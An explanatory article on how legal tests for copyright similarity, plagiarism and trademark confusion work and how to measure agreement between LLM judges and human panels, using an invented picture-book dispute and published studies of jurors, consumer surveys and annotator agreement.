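# Language models as judges of copyright similarity, plagiarism and trademark confusion

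## What do substantial similarity, plagiarism and likelihood of confusion ask a judge to decide?

Judges, juries, trademark examiners and university committees often have to decide whether one thing is too much like another. In copyright, the test is *substantial similarity*, or whether a work takes enough of another's protected expression to infringe. In trademark law, it is *likelihood of confusion*, or whether buyers would probably mistake the source or sponsorship of goods. *Plagiarism* means presenting another's words, code or ideas as one's own, and institutions judge it whether or not anyone has broken a law. All three are holistic standards, meaning that the decision-maker makes an overall judgment without a fixed formula or weights. Researchers have begun to ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, such questions and compare their answers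 with people's, but the comparison means little unless we know what the people were deciding.

Two invented picture books show how the three tests differ. Ana Reyes writes and paints *Otto Minds the Lamp*, the first of several books in a series called Harbor Lights. Fishermen chase Otto, an otter, off the quay. One stormy night the lighthouse lamp fails, so Otto fills jam jars with fireflies and hangs them along the rail. The boats come home, and in the morning somebody has left a herring on the step. Two years later Ben Cole, a final-year illustration student, submits *Bramble's Bright Idea* as a graded project and then sells it to a small publisher. Bramble is a badger, and Cole uses paper collage instead of Reyes's watercolor. But in his story too, the lamp fails, Bramble hangs up jars of fireflies, the boats come home and somebody leaves a fish on the step. Four of Cole's sentences match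 Reyes's almost word for word, and he doesn't acknowledge her book. The publisher calls the new series Harbour Light Tales.

### Copyright in the United States

American courts divide the copyright claim into two questions. The first, copying in fact, is whether the defendant used the earlier work. Two people who independently write the same story can each own their version, and neither infringes. Direct proof of copying, such as an admission, is often missing. Asay (2022) explains in *An Empirical Study of Copyright's Substantial Similarity Test* that courts then usually infer copying from both evidence that the defendant had access to the earlier work and similarities that suggest copying. If Reyes's book was in Cole's college library, the four matching sentences will probably be enough to show that Cole copied from it.

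The harder question is improper appropriation, or whether the defendant took a substantial amount of material that copyright protects. Copyright does not protect ideas, facts, functional elements or anything in the public domain. Reyes cannot own the idea of a despised animal rescuing the people who despised it, but she can own her sentences, which are expression. Whether the fireflies in jam jars and the herring on the step count as idea or expression depends on how much detail the decision-maker uses to describe them, and the doctrine does not fix the right amount.

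Some courts use "substantial similarity" both for the whole test and for the resemblance that suggests copying at the first stage. Others, particularly in the Second Circuit (the federal appeals court that covers New York), call that resemblance "probative similarity". The question of whether two works are substantially similar is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the stage.

Courts have several ways of deciding whether the taking was improper. One, abstraction-filtration-comparison, comes from a software case, *Computer Associates v. Altai*. As Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) summarize it in *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine*, the court breaks the code into structural components, filters out what is not expressive, and compares the rest. Applied to the picture books, abstraction describes the story at several levels, from "an animal saves some sailors" through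 the sequence of scenes down to the wording of each page. Filtration then removes the rescue theme, the storm that almost any lighthouse story would have, and the fact that fireflies glow. That leaves perhaps the particular order of events, the jars on the rail, the herring and the four sentences. The court looks for these elements in Cole's book and finds most of them there.

The ordinary-observer test relies much less on analysis. The judge or juror asks whether an ordinary member of the public would find the works substantially alike. Some courts use a "more discerning observer" when a large amount of unprotected material might mislead an ordinary one. Others compare the works' "total concept and feel", reasoning that an author can combine unprotected elements into a whole that deserves protection, which a court would miss if it examined only the protected elements. The Ninth Circuit,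 which covers California and much of the West, combines analysis with an observer's response. The court first analyzes the elements of each work objectively, with experts if needed (the "extrinsic" step), and the judge or juror then responds more subjectively, often as an ordinary reasonable person would (the "intrinsic" step).

These methods can give different answers for the same two books. A reader who goes by overall impression may see a collage badger beside a watercolor otter and find little in common. A court that dissects first will give more weight to the sentences and the jars. Asay reviewed a random sample of 1,005 opinions from 1978 to 2020 and found no dominant approach to improper appropriation, even within many circuits. Judges normally mixed several subtests in one opinion. Wei and colleagues think this inconsistency may make the standard hard to turn into an algorithm, since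 judges do not agree on which elements are expressive.

### Copyright in the European Union

European Union law now differs from the "total concept and feel" approach. In December 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on two joined disputes, Mio and konektra, one about dining tables and the other about a modular furniture system, USM Haller. A Swedish court had asked whether infringement requires recognizable copying of creative elements or whether the same overall impression is enough. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Urteil des Gerichtshofs (Erste Kammer)* (2025) requires a national court to find first that someone used creative elements of the protected work without consent, and then to determine whether those elements, which express the author's free and creative choices, reappear recognizably in the accused object. The judges reasoned that a comparison of overall impressions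 cannot be decisive because that criterion belongs to design law, a separate right in the appearance of products. The court puts this more strongly in its formal answer and in its press release, *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025), where it describes the same overall visual impression as "irrelevant".

The case concerned furniture, but the directive the judges were interpreting also governs copyright in books. Copying even a comparatively small part of a work can infringe if that part expresses the author's own intellectual creation, so Cole's four sentences might infringe by themselves, however different the two books look. Following the same trend or artistic movement does not infringe unless the later author takes concretely identifiable creative elements. A third book that shared Reyes's palette and mood but none of her particulars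 should therefore be safe in Europe, though an American court that judges by overall feel might hesitate. Independent creation is a complete defence, as in the United States.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the ruling to USM Haller on 2 July 2026 and dropped the overall-impression comparison it had used in a 2022 case about Porsche. But according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Copyright after Mio and konektra* (2026), the German judges still require a court to consider the accused object as a whole, and not the copied elements in isolation. A good deal of overall judgment therefore remains, and the court has to decide which choices were creative and whether they are still recognizable. In *CJEU broadly follows AG and recognizability approach in Mio/konektra judgment*, the copyright scholar Eleonora Rosati (2025) objects that the CJEU never said who must be able to recognize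 them. Her examples are an interior designer, a lay person and an AI model trained on hundreds of thousands of furniture designs, and there is no reason to expect all three to recognize the same things.

### Trademarks

Buyers use a trademark to tell whose goods they are looking at, so the trademark dispute between Reyes and Cole's publisher concerns the two series names, not the otters, jars or borrowed sentences. In the United States, a single book's title cannot be registered as a trademark, but a series name can, because it indicates that each work comes from the same source. LAIPLA's *Single book title fails to function as a trademark says TTAB* gives The Magic School Bus as an example. The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) requires evidence that a series exists, and its *Submitting Evidence of Series of Creative Works* sets the minimum for books at two different covers.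 Reyes can meet that requirement because she has several Harbor Lights titles in print.

The test then depends on the state of mind of an imagined buyer, whom European lawyers call the average consumer and American courts call the reasonably prudent consumer. In a dispute between the insurer Allstate and the carmaker Kia, the court asked whether confusion was probable, since a mere possibility is not enough (the opinion is reproduced on FindLaw). The buyer compares the two books from memory rather than side by side, because she saw one of them at a friend's house in the spring and only half remembers the name.

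USPTO examiners use the thirteen DuPont factors, named after a 1973 decision, but consider only those that are relevant to the case and on which there is evidence. MEK IP Law's *DuPont Factors for Likelihood of Confusion* identifies the similarity of the marks and the relatedness of the goods as the two key factors. The table describes the main factors in plain words and applies them to the invented series.

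| Factor | The question in plain words | Harbor Lights and Harbour Light Tales |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the marks | Do the names look or sound alike, mean the same, or leave a similar impression? | Very close; "Tales" only describes the goods |
| Relatedness of the goods | Would buyers expect one company to sell both? | Both are picture books |
| Trade channels | Do the goods reach buyers in the same places? | Same shops, probably the same shelf |
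| Care taken by buyers | Do people look closely before they pay? | A hurried gift-buyer may not; a librarian will |
| Strength of the earlier mark | How firmly do buyers tie the name to one source? | Depends on sales, and on how many other publishers use similar names |
| Actual confusion | Has anyone already made the mistake? | Misdirected orders would count; their absence settles nothing |

Likelihood of confusion depends on the goods as well as the similarity of the names. USPTO's *Likelihood of confusion* points out that different owners can register Dove for soap and Dove for ice cream bars, because the goods are too different for buyers to assume they come from the same source.

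In June 2026, the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board, the USPTO's appeal tribunal, upheld a refusal to register JETPACK HOM(M)E for clothing when another owner already had JETPACK for backpacks and carrying bags (*In re Ryan Morar*, 2026). The judges gave most weight to the first word, since buyers tend to remember it and "homme" (French for "man") merely describes men's clothes. A shopper might take the new name for the bag company's menswear line. What the applicant meant by the odd spelling did not matter, because only the buyer's perception counts. The examining attorney had shown that companies such as Ralph Lauren and Gap sell both clothes and bags under one name and through the same channels. The applicant's lawyer wrote that the two marks had coexisted for about nine years without known confusion, but a statement in a brief is not evidence, so the judges treated that factor as neutral.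 They weighed the findings together without assigning numbers to them.

Courts that hear infringement suits use their own lists of factors. The Ninth Circuit's *E. & J. Gallo Winery v. Grenade Beverage, LLC* (2016) has eight, including the defendant's intent in choosing the name and the likelihood that a company will expand into new products. In the notes to its model jury instructions, the Ninth Circuit tells jurors to consider all the relevant evidence and not to focus on any one factor. An older USPTO guidance page, *Likelihood of Confusion*, states that "no strict mechanical test exists". In Europe, too, the similarity of a sign to a trademark depends on the overall impression, according to lecture notes from the University of Greifswald (2026). A European judge may therefore have to rely on overall impression when comparing the series names but disregard it when comparing the books.

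### Plagiarism

Cole's college complains instead that it graded him for work it took to be his when part of it was somebody else's. Plagiarism is about credit and has little to do with ownership. If Cole had copied his four sentences from a Victorian storybook long out of copyright, he would have infringed nobody's rights but would still have plagiarized. If Reyes had given him permission to copy, he would be safe from a lawsuit, but the examiners would be just as misled about who wrote the sentences. A footnote crediting Reyes can fix the plagiarism, but it doesn't change the infringement.

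Plagiarism also covers more than copyright does, because it includes taking ideas. A scholar who takes another's unpublished argument and rewrites every sentence has taken no protected expression but may still lose a job over it. Which borrowing counts as plagiarism depends on the field. Picture-book authors don't cite a source for the idea of a brave animal, and programmers routinely reuse standard snippets of code that an instructor may forbid in a first-year assignment. Institutions also differ on whether carelessness is enough or the student must have meant to deceive. A committee looking at *Bramble's Bright Idea* would have little difficulty judging the sentences. The plot would be harder, because illustrators often retell stories, and the committee would have to decide whether readers in that field would expect Cole to name his source.

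### Who gives the verdict

In an American copyright suit, a judge may end the case early if only one outcome is reasonable. Otherwise the question usually goes to a jury. In the EU, national judges decide the case, and the Court of Justice only interprets the law. A US trademark application goes first to a single examining attorney, whose decision can be appealed to the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board. A judge or jury decides trademark infringement suits. Plagiarism cases typically go to an academic committee, or to an editor if the work has appeared in a journal.

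None of these people has an answer key, because whether Cole took "too much" has no settled answer until somebody with authority gives one, and a higher authority may then change it. The maker of the USM Haller furniture won on copyright in the first German court and lost in the second, and the Federal Court of Justice sent the case back for another decision. (That dispute was over whether the design qualified for protection at all, which is decided before any comparison.) Judges who agree on the law can also disagree on the result. In the Ninth Circuit's *Ironhawk Tech. v. Dropbox* (2021), the dissenting judge accepted the majority's general trademark principles but disagreed about whether a reasonable jury could find confusion. Anyone who grades a machine on such questions has to choose a *reference answer*, such as a court decision or the majority view of a panel, and the grade can be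 no more reliable than that choice.

### The LLM judge

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it writes an answer by making that prediction repeatedly. Many current models can also read images. The *prompt* is everything the user gives the model, including instructions, documents, pictures and the question. *Temperature* is a setting that controls randomness. At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the likeliest word, while a higher one lets less likely words through, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts on different runs. An *LLM judge* is a large language model prompted to score or decide a case. For Reyes and Cole, the prompt might contain scans of both books, a statement of the legal test and a request for a verdict with reasons. Whoever writes that statement is making a legal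 choice, because a question like "Do these two books feel alike?" is close to what some American courts ask but is the wrong test under Mio and konektra.

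## How consistent are the people against whom models are measured?

When a model's answer differs from a reference answer given by a jury, a sample of shoppers or a court, some of the difference may come from inconsistency among the people. They might answer differently after hearing one more fact, and another group might disagree with them. In experiments, human judges agree almost perfectly about easy pairs and much less about close ones. Facts the law treats as irrelevant can also change how alike two works seem to the judges in these experiments.

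### Knowing that someone copied

American jurors seldom compare two works without knowing the background. By the time they compare Reyes's book with Cole's, they have probably heard how long Reyes worked on hers, how it sold and whether Cole had access to it. They must then ignore all that and compare only the books. In *Judging Similarity*, Balganesh, Manta and Wilkinson-Ryan (2014) tested whether people can do this.

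In one study, 152 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for short online tasks, each saw eight pairs of images. One group read that the maker of the second image had copied the first, while the other read that the maker had not known about it. Although both groups were told to base their answers entirely on the works themselves, the mean similarity rating on a scale from 1 to 7 was 4.61 in the group that read about copying and 4.28 in the other (p = .009; chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in a hundred).

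The difference of a third of a point is small, and it varied between pairs. The pair labeled "American Gothic" got 4.83 and 4.84, while one pair of rugs got 4.20 and 3.51. Only two pairs, both of rugs, showed a significant difference individually, and without them the overall difference is not significant at the usual .05 level (p = .068). Everyone read one statement or the other, so it is also unclear whether being told of copying raised the ratings or being told of independent creation lowered them.

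A second experiment came closer to a trial. Its 493 participants read an explanation of substantial similarity and liability, learned that one photograph was a copy of another, and rated only that pair, from 1 to 10. Some read that the original photographer had spent about two months designing and setting up the shot, and others that it had taken ten minutes. The mean rating was 7.21 among those told two months and 6.71 among those told ten minutes (p = .030), and 28.7% of the first group gave a 9 or 10, compared with 20.1% of the second. Whether other participants read that sales of the original had fallen by more than 60% or had not changed made no difference.

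The sales comparison had only 141 people, however, against 352 for labor. The researchers dropped the sales question when early results showed no effect, to put more people into the labor comparison. Choosing the sample size after seeing some results makes a false positive more likely, so the labor effect needs to be replicated before anyone relies on its exact size.

Balganesh and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is attention. A person who hears that an image is a copy looks for similarities and finds them, or starts by assuming that copies are very alike and doesn't adjust enough for the differences. The second is motivated reasoning. The person thinks copying is wrong, wants the copier held responsible, and shifts their rating toward the answer that would lead to that. Attention could easily explain the results of the experiment with eight pairs, but it explains the labor effect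 poorly, because everyone in that comparison already knew about the copying, and two months of preparation do not make similarities easier to spot.

Labor might matter for either of two moral reasons. People may feel that hard work gives the creator a stronger property right, so less similarity should be enough to violate it. Or they may see copying as free-riding, and think it worse to take two months of somebody's effort than ten minutes. We cannot tell these intuitions apart from the ratings, and a juror could easily have both. American law officially rejects the first, since the Supreme Court held in *Feist* (1991) that copyright does not reward "sweat of the brow".

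The effects might be larger in real trials, because the online instructions were neutral and brief, with no sympathetic author on the witness stand and no obviously greedy copier. They might also be smaller, because jurors spend much longer on the question than someone earning fifty cents for a two-minute survey, and one fact about labor could matter less among days of evidence. Participants also rated similarity without deciding whether it was "substantial", so a half-point difference would probably change the verdict only in a close case, though Balganesh and colleagues point out that close cases are the ones that tend to reach court.

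### Who made the picture

*AI Artists on the Stand* (Avery and Schuster, *UC Irvine Law Review*, 2025) tested whether people judge a picture differently when they learn that it was made with an AI image generator. In July 2023, 397 US residents read about a large company that wanted advertising pictures in the style of a painter named Jessica Cassatt. In one version the company hired a freelance designer, and in the other it used an AI art generator. Both groups saw the same pictures. The researchers used two sets of images and swapped which one served as the original, so that a peculiarity of one picture could not explain the result. They told all participants that copyright does not protect style.

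In October 2023 they repeated the experiment with 204 new people, a small business instead of a large company, and a single pair of images. The table gives mean agreement with three statements, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

| Statement | July, human designer | July, AI | October, human designer | October, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The works are substantially similar | 2.60 | 3.32 | 2.29 | 2.92 |
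| I would sue if I owned the original | 2.50 | 3.36 | 2.09 | 2.92 |
| As a juror, I would find infringement | 2.35 | 3.20 | 1.95 | 2.77 |

The midpoint of the scale is 3, so the average July participant leaned against infringement when a person had made the picture and slightly toward it when an AI had. In October both averages were below the midpoint, but the gap between them was nearly as large. The July participants also chose harsher remedies when the company had used AI. They awarded mean damages of $7,719 when it had and $5,931 when it had not, although that difference could be due to chance (p = .06).

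Disagreement within each group was larger than the effect of the AI label. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around their mean, was slightly above 2 for the infringement question in both July groups. Answers picked at random from the seven-point scale would have a standard deviation of 2. Different image sets could have caused some of that spread, but in October everyone saw the same pair, and the standard deviation among people who had also read the same story was still about 1.9.

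Avery and Schuster's participants rated how much the pictures resembled each other at 4.10 for AI and 3.81 for the designer, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their opinions of the process differed much more. They thought the AI picture had taken less effort (1.19 against 2.32) and that using it was a less fair business practice (2.05 against 2.91). They seem to have seen roughly the same likeness but drawn different legal conclusions, which fits motivated reasoning better than an explanation based on attention. Another possibility is that many people in 2023 assumed that image generators work by copying. That belief would be relevant to whether anyone copied, but not to how much of the painter's expression ended up in the advertisement.

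In *The AI Penalty*, Lee and Moshirnia ran a separate simulated lawsuit over visual works and also found that people were more likely to find infringement when they read that the defendant's work was AI-generated. In the University of Miami's *AI artwork faces higher legal scrutiny, study finds* (2025), Avery says the cause is still unclear and reports that forthcoming research finds the same penalty in patent and trade secret disputes. Avery and Schuster expect people to judge AI work less harshly as they get used to it, and recommend dating such findings and repeating the tests. A panel from the summer of 2023 may therefore be a poor stand-in for a jury in late 2026.

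### Listeners, algorithms and courts

*Perceptual and automated estimates of infringement in 40 music copyright cases* (Yuan, Cronin and colleagues, 2023) covers real disputes from 1915 to 2018, 30 from the United States and ten from six other jurisdictions. The official outcome was infringement in 18 cases and no infringement in 22. Of the 51 participants, 28 heard the disputed passages as recorded. The other 23 judged a plain piano version of each melody and, separately, the written lyrics. All of them read instructions adapted from real jury instructions, rated similarity from 1 to 5 and said whether the second song infringed the first.

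Listeners' verdicts matched the official outcome 57.9% of the time with full recordings, 57.5% with the melody and 51.5% with the lyrics. Someone who always answered "no infringement" would have matched it 55% of the time. The listeners leaned toward that answer and matched the courts more often in cases the defendants had won.

Listeners' similarity ratings were more informative than their verdicts. Yuan and colleagues averaged the ratings for each pair of songs and looked for the cutoff that best separated the infringing pairs from the others. With full recordings, the best cutoff classified 83% of the cases correctly. Listeners were fairly good at ranking the pairs, but they required more similarity than the courts did before calling a pair infringing.

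The researchers then tried two automated measures. One, percent melodic identity, puts both melodies in the same key, ignores rhythm, lines up the notes and counts those that match:

percent melodic identity = 100 × (number of identical notes) ÷ (average length of the two melodies)

With its best cutoff, 44.6%, the melody measure classified 30 of the 40 cases correctly (75%), three fewer than the listeners. A program that compares overall sound, particularly timbre, got 27 right. All these scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each cutoff knowing the outcomes. When they used cutoffs from earlier, partly overlapping sets of cases, the melody measure got 27 or 28 right and the timbre program got 24.

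How a model compares with these people depends on which human score is used. A model that matched 70% of the outcomes would do better than the typical listener's verdict, at 58%, but worse than the pooled ratings, at 83%. Some of the improvement from 58% to 83% comes from averaging many listeners and some from changing the threshold for infringement, so a fair test would make the same adjustments for the model. All but three participants were native speakers of Chinese, while most of the songs were in English, which may partly explain why judgments based on the lyrics alone were no better than chance.

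Court decisions are also an imperfect reference answer. Few people pay for a trial they are almost certain to lose, so the clearest disputes usually settle or are dropped, and those that lead to a published decision are disproportionately hard. In a pilot study with 20 listeners, Yuan and colleagues mixed in random pairs of undisputed songs. Listeners judged nearly all of those correctly but only 50 to 60% of the disputed pairs. The set of 40 did include one clear case, a Japanese dispute over two choruses with identical melodies, which ended without a court decision when the publisher apologized and fired the songwriter.

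Some outcomes depend on facts that listeners cannot hear in the music. In *Selle v. Gibb*, about the Bee Gees' "How Deep Is Your Love", the melodies were remarkably similar, but the defendants won because they were so unlikely to have known the earlier song. *Vargas v. Pfizer* concerned two nearly identical drum patterns that were too common to show copying. A listener who correctly heard either pair as very similar would still have predicted the wrong result. Conversely, listeners gave the full recordings of George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" and the song it was said to copy less than 2 out of 5 for similarity, but the melodies share more than half their notes, and the judge decided that Harrison had copied subconsciously.

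Courts can also be wrong, or at least disagree. Marvin Gaye's family won more than $5 million in a copyright case over Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams's "Blurred Lines". A dissenting appeal judge accused the family's expert of cherry-picking brief snippets, and Yuan and colleagues found the "signature phrase" no more similar than two random melodies from the same scales might be. Later courts rejected comparable claims against Led Zeppelin and Katy Perry. "Blurred Lines" still counts as infringement in the data, so a listener who agrees with the dissent is marked wrong.

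The outcome can depend on which version of a song the jury hears. In the "Blurred Lines" case, the parties argued about whether jurors should hear Gaye's full recording or only a performance of the sheet music filed with the Copyright Office. In an experiment described by Yuan and colleagues, Jamie Lund (2011) found that changes in tempo, key or orchestration altered people's infringement judgments even when the melodies stayed the same. A recording therefore gives a listener, or a model that processes audio, different evidence than a score does.

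### How sure consumers are

In trademark cases, the human answer often comes from a survey that one of the parties paid for. The survey measures the percentage of consumers who appear confused, and about a quarter is usually enough to support a claim. Beebe, Germano and colleagues (2023), in *Consumer Uncertainty in Trademark Law*, reran the standard types of survey and also asked people how sure they were.

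In one test, 102 people saw two flavored vodkas, Johnny Love and Pucker, which both have a picture of lips on the bottle. When asked whether one company or two made them, 24.5% said one. But only 15.7% of the sample gave that answer and thought it very likely or definitely correct, and 2% were certain. Half of the sample had no opinion, were guessing or thought their answer only "somewhat likely".

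Open-ended questions produced even more guessing. Anheuser-Busch, which brews Budweiser, had opposed a trademark application for WineBud with a survey in which 24% of 400 people connected the wine with the brewer or one of its brands. The Trademark Trial and Appeal Board found the survey convincing. When Beebe and colleagues put similar questions to 1,034 wine buyers, 183 (17.7%) made the same connection. Of these, 81 said they were guessing and 64 thought their answer only somewhat likely to be right. The other 38, or 3.7% of the sample, were confident.

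Beebe and colleagues also reran a survey about whether Pretzel Crisps is a brand name or a generic term. In the original, prepared by an expert for litigation, 55% called it a brand name. In the rerun, which used the same method with 81 people, only 27% did. The two surveys' results were mostly within a few points of each other on six easier terms, such as Sun Chips and macadamia nuts. Nearly half the people in the rerun were unsure about Pretzel Crisps, and Beebe and colleagues suspect that weak beliefs caused the reversal, although they could not go back and test the original sample. The surveys tested whether a name can work as a trademark at all, not whether people confuse it with another, but they show that two human panels can give opposite answers to the same hard question.

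Survey results also depend on how "don't know" answers are treated. One standard survey format is named after a lawsuit over the soft drinks Squirt and Quirst. In that case's survey, interviewers in Chicago first played radio advertisements for the drinks, and 34% of shoppers thought one company made both, while 11% volunteered that they didn't know. In Phoenix, without the advertisements, the figures were 23% and 43%. Among people who gave a definite answer, the two cities were close, at 38% and 41%, so most of the difference in apparent confusion came from how many people said they didn't know.

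Beebe and colleagues argue that weak beliefs have less influence on what people buy, and that a survey showing only weak beliefs should not be enough to win a case. Courts might reasonably disagree, since a hurried gift-buyer may well pick up a Harbour Light Tales book on a vague impression that it belongs to Reyes's series. But a reference answer that records only "confused" or "not confused" gives a guess the same weight as a firm belief, so a model cannot use it to distinguish the two.

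### Checking a survey against brain scans

A survey's wording can also slant its results, and the slant is hard to prove when nobody knows the true answer. Zhang, Good and colleagues (2023), in *From scanner to court*, deliberately slanted some surveys and looked for a measure that the wording could not affect. They asked respondents how similar various products looked to Reese's Peanut Butter Cups or to OxiClean, a laundry product. One version favored the plaintiff by calling the lookalikes "copycats", another favored the defendant by calling companies that sue "trademark bullies", and a third was meant to be neutral. They also varied the question format, the definition of similarity and the answer scale.

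Each survey produced the result it was slanted toward. In the survey that favored the plaintiff, an invented candy called Pieces seemed far more similar to Reese's than any other competitor did. In the one that favored the defendant, it scored about the same as the others.

The researchers then showed product pictures to 26 people in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The participants did not know the purpose of the study and did not have to judge anything. The method relies on repetition suppression, which means that the brain responds less to an image if it has just processed the same or a similar one. In each test, participants saw a competitor's product and then Reese's or OxiClean, and the researchers measured the response to the second picture in the fusiform gyrus, an area that helps people recognize objects. A weaker response meant greater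 similarity. The researchers scaled the results from 0 to 1, where 0 was the competitor that weakened the response least and 1 was the original product shown twice in a row.

This index correlated well with the neutral survey, at 0.86 for candy and 0.71 for cleaning products, where 1 would be perfect. Christopher Buccafusco notes in a review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, that the index had no significant correlation with either slanted survey. With so few products, that is only weak evidence of bias. The researchers had also deliberately begun with strong slants, and a lawyer's survey would probably be subtler.

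Buccafusco adds that a scan can't show whether people are responding to the features that trademark law protects, or whether they are confused. The Mercedes logo looks a lot like a peace sign, but people don't necessarily mix them up. He sees scans as a way to find out which cheap survey designs are reliable, and does not suggest scanning people for every lawsuit.

### What it means to match people

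Suppose 100 jurors compare Reyes's book with Cole's, and 55 find no infringement. A model that also finds no infringement scores 100% if the reference answer is the majority verdict. If the test compares it with each juror separately, it scores 55%. Two jurors picked at random would agree with each other about half the time (0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505). All three numbers are correct, but a report that gave only the first would make an almost evenly divided panel look unanimous. Now suppose the jurors learn that Cole used an image generator, and ten of the 55 switch to finding infringement. The majority now finds infringement, so the same answer from the model is marked wrong, although neither book has changed.

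Researchers need to know how well people agree with one another on the same pairs, by the same measure, before concluding that a model falls short of people. If two human panels disagree as much as the Pretzel Crisps surveys did, a model that disagrees with one of them may be no worse than the other panel. Researchers should also report hard pairs separately from easy ones to show that a model matches people. Nearly any competent judge would get an excellent score on a test made up mostly of unrelated songs, so that score would be little evidence of how well a model judges the disputes that reach a court.

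The people and the model also need the same information. If the jurors know that Cole copied and the model sees only the two books, they are answering different questions. Even very close agreement can be undesirable, because a model that perfectly imitated Avery and Schuster's participants would also penalize AI-made pictures. Whether models do this without being trained to imitate people is a separate empirical question. For close cases, researchers would do better to compare the model's answers over repeated runs with the full spread of people's answers, and how sure they were, than with a single verdict.

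## How can agreement between a model and a human panel be measured?

Researchers can compare an LLM judge's answers with past court verdicts, with a panel's majority answer, or with the share of the panel that chose each answer. Studies often mix these standards, and a model can match one without matching the others.

A model that reproduces a panel's split can agree with individual panelists less often than a model that always gives the majority's answer. Suppose 100 jurors compare two books, and 60 find infringement while 40 do not. A court later finds no infringement. A model that answers "infringement" every time matches the majority but not the court, and its output doesn't show that 40 jurors disagreed. A second model answers "infringement" on 60 runs out of 100. It reproduces the split exactly, but any single run has a 40% chance of contradicting the majority. The first model agrees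 with a randomly chosen juror 60% of the time, and the second only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a model predicts the spread of opinion. It averages, across items, the absolute difference between the share of people who said yes and the share the model predicted. On this measure, the first model above would be off by 0.40 and the second by 0. The paper also checks whether a model is less certain on the items that divide people more. A model that predicts 80% of jurors will find infringement when only 20% do can still pass this check, because it has the amount of disagreement right even though it has the majority wrong.

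The tests covered hate speech, emotions in online posts and preferences between chatbot answers. On items that had divided people, models trained to reason using problems with a single checkable answer predicted the split better than their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of comparisons. The way the models were asked mattered even more. On those items, asking what proportion of people would say yes predicted the split better than asking ten times for the most likely answer in 98% of comparisons. Repeated asking was usually better for predicting the majority answer. This suggests that asking a model how a jury would divide is more reliable than inferring the split from repeated yes-or-no verdicts.

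### One table, several scores

Most published scores use a single reference answer for each case. The simplest is *accuracy*:

accuracy = cases the model got right ÷ all cases

Its meaning depends on the *base rate*, the share of cases in the test set that belong to one class:

base rate of infringement = infringing cases ÷ all cases

In this invented test, a panel's majority found infringement in 10 of 100 disputes.

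| | Panel: infringing | Panel: not infringing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: infringing | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Model: not infringing | 8 | 88 | 96 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The model is right in 2 + 88 = 90 of the 100 cases, so its accuracy is 90%. But it missed eight of the ten infringing works, and it would have had the same accuracy if it had answered "not infringing" every time.

*F1* shows the problem, because it combines precision (how many of the cases the model flagged were infringing) with recall (how many of the infringing cases it flagged):

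F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50 and recall is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.20, which gives an F1 of 0.29. But F1 depends on which class the researcher is looking for, and the same table gives an F1 of 0.95 for the works that do not infringe.

*Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement that two judges would reach by chance if each kept to their own overall rate of saying yes:

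kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The panel labels 10% of cases "infringing" and the model labels 4%. By chance, both would choose "infringing" in 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.4% of cases and "not infringing" in 0.90 × 0.96 = 86.4%, so they would agree in 86.8%. Their observed agreement is 90%, which gives a kappa of (0.900 − 0.868) ÷ (1 − 0.868) = 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A model that gave every case the same label would have a kappa of exactly 0.

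Kappa can be unstable too when one answer is rare. There were so few infringing works in the table above that if the model had caught one more, kappa would have risen from 0.24 to 0.36. Kappa also depends on how chance agreement is defined. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, explain that another version, Randolph's kappa, assumes that every answer is equally likely by chance. With two possible answers, chance agreement is then 50%, and the same table scores 0.80 instead of 0.24. A paper that reports "kappa" without naming the version could mean either one.

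Real human coders produce the same pattern. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had three people sort political texts into categories. Few of the texts concerned commercial issues, and pairs of coders agreed 90% of the time on whether a text did. But Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two coders, was only 0.37.

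### The human ceiling

Researchers often treat people's agreement with one another as a *human ceiling*, the most anyone could reasonably expect of the model. A kappa as low as 0.24 might be as good as people achieve with one another on the same disputes.

*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to judge which of two automatically written research reports was better. To check its judgments, the researchers recruited 50 people online with graduate degrees and relevant expertise, and had five of them compare each of ten pairs of reports. The model agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The model chose the majority's answer on eight of the ten pairs. Artiles and colleagues conclude that the model follows expert consensus more closely than a typical expert does.

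Ten pairs are too few to establish that. The 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58% agreement with one another. The comparison also favors any judge that tends to side with the majority. When five experts split three to two, the majority's answer matches 60% of them, but only four of the ten possible pairings of experts agree. If the 58% is a simple average over all pairings, a judge that always gave the majority's answer would have scored between 72% and 78%. Agreement between individual experts is therefore a fair benchmark for replacing one panel member, but it is not the highest score a judge could reach.

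Nakamura and colleagues provide much broader evidence that recent models can match people. The three researchers and 13 models followed the same instructions on 14 tasks, with 100 texts in each. On the seven tasks where people agreed more, average alpha was 0.61 among the people and, excluding the oldest model, 0.47 to 0.64 between the people and each model. On the other seven, it was 0.28 among the people and 0.29 to 0.44 between the people and the same models. The models also disagreed with one another mostly on texts that divided the people. So when a model's answer differs from one person's, the cause may be an ambiguous text or unclear instructions rather than an error by the model. However, the coders had no training or practice round, and a trained team would probably have set a higher standard.

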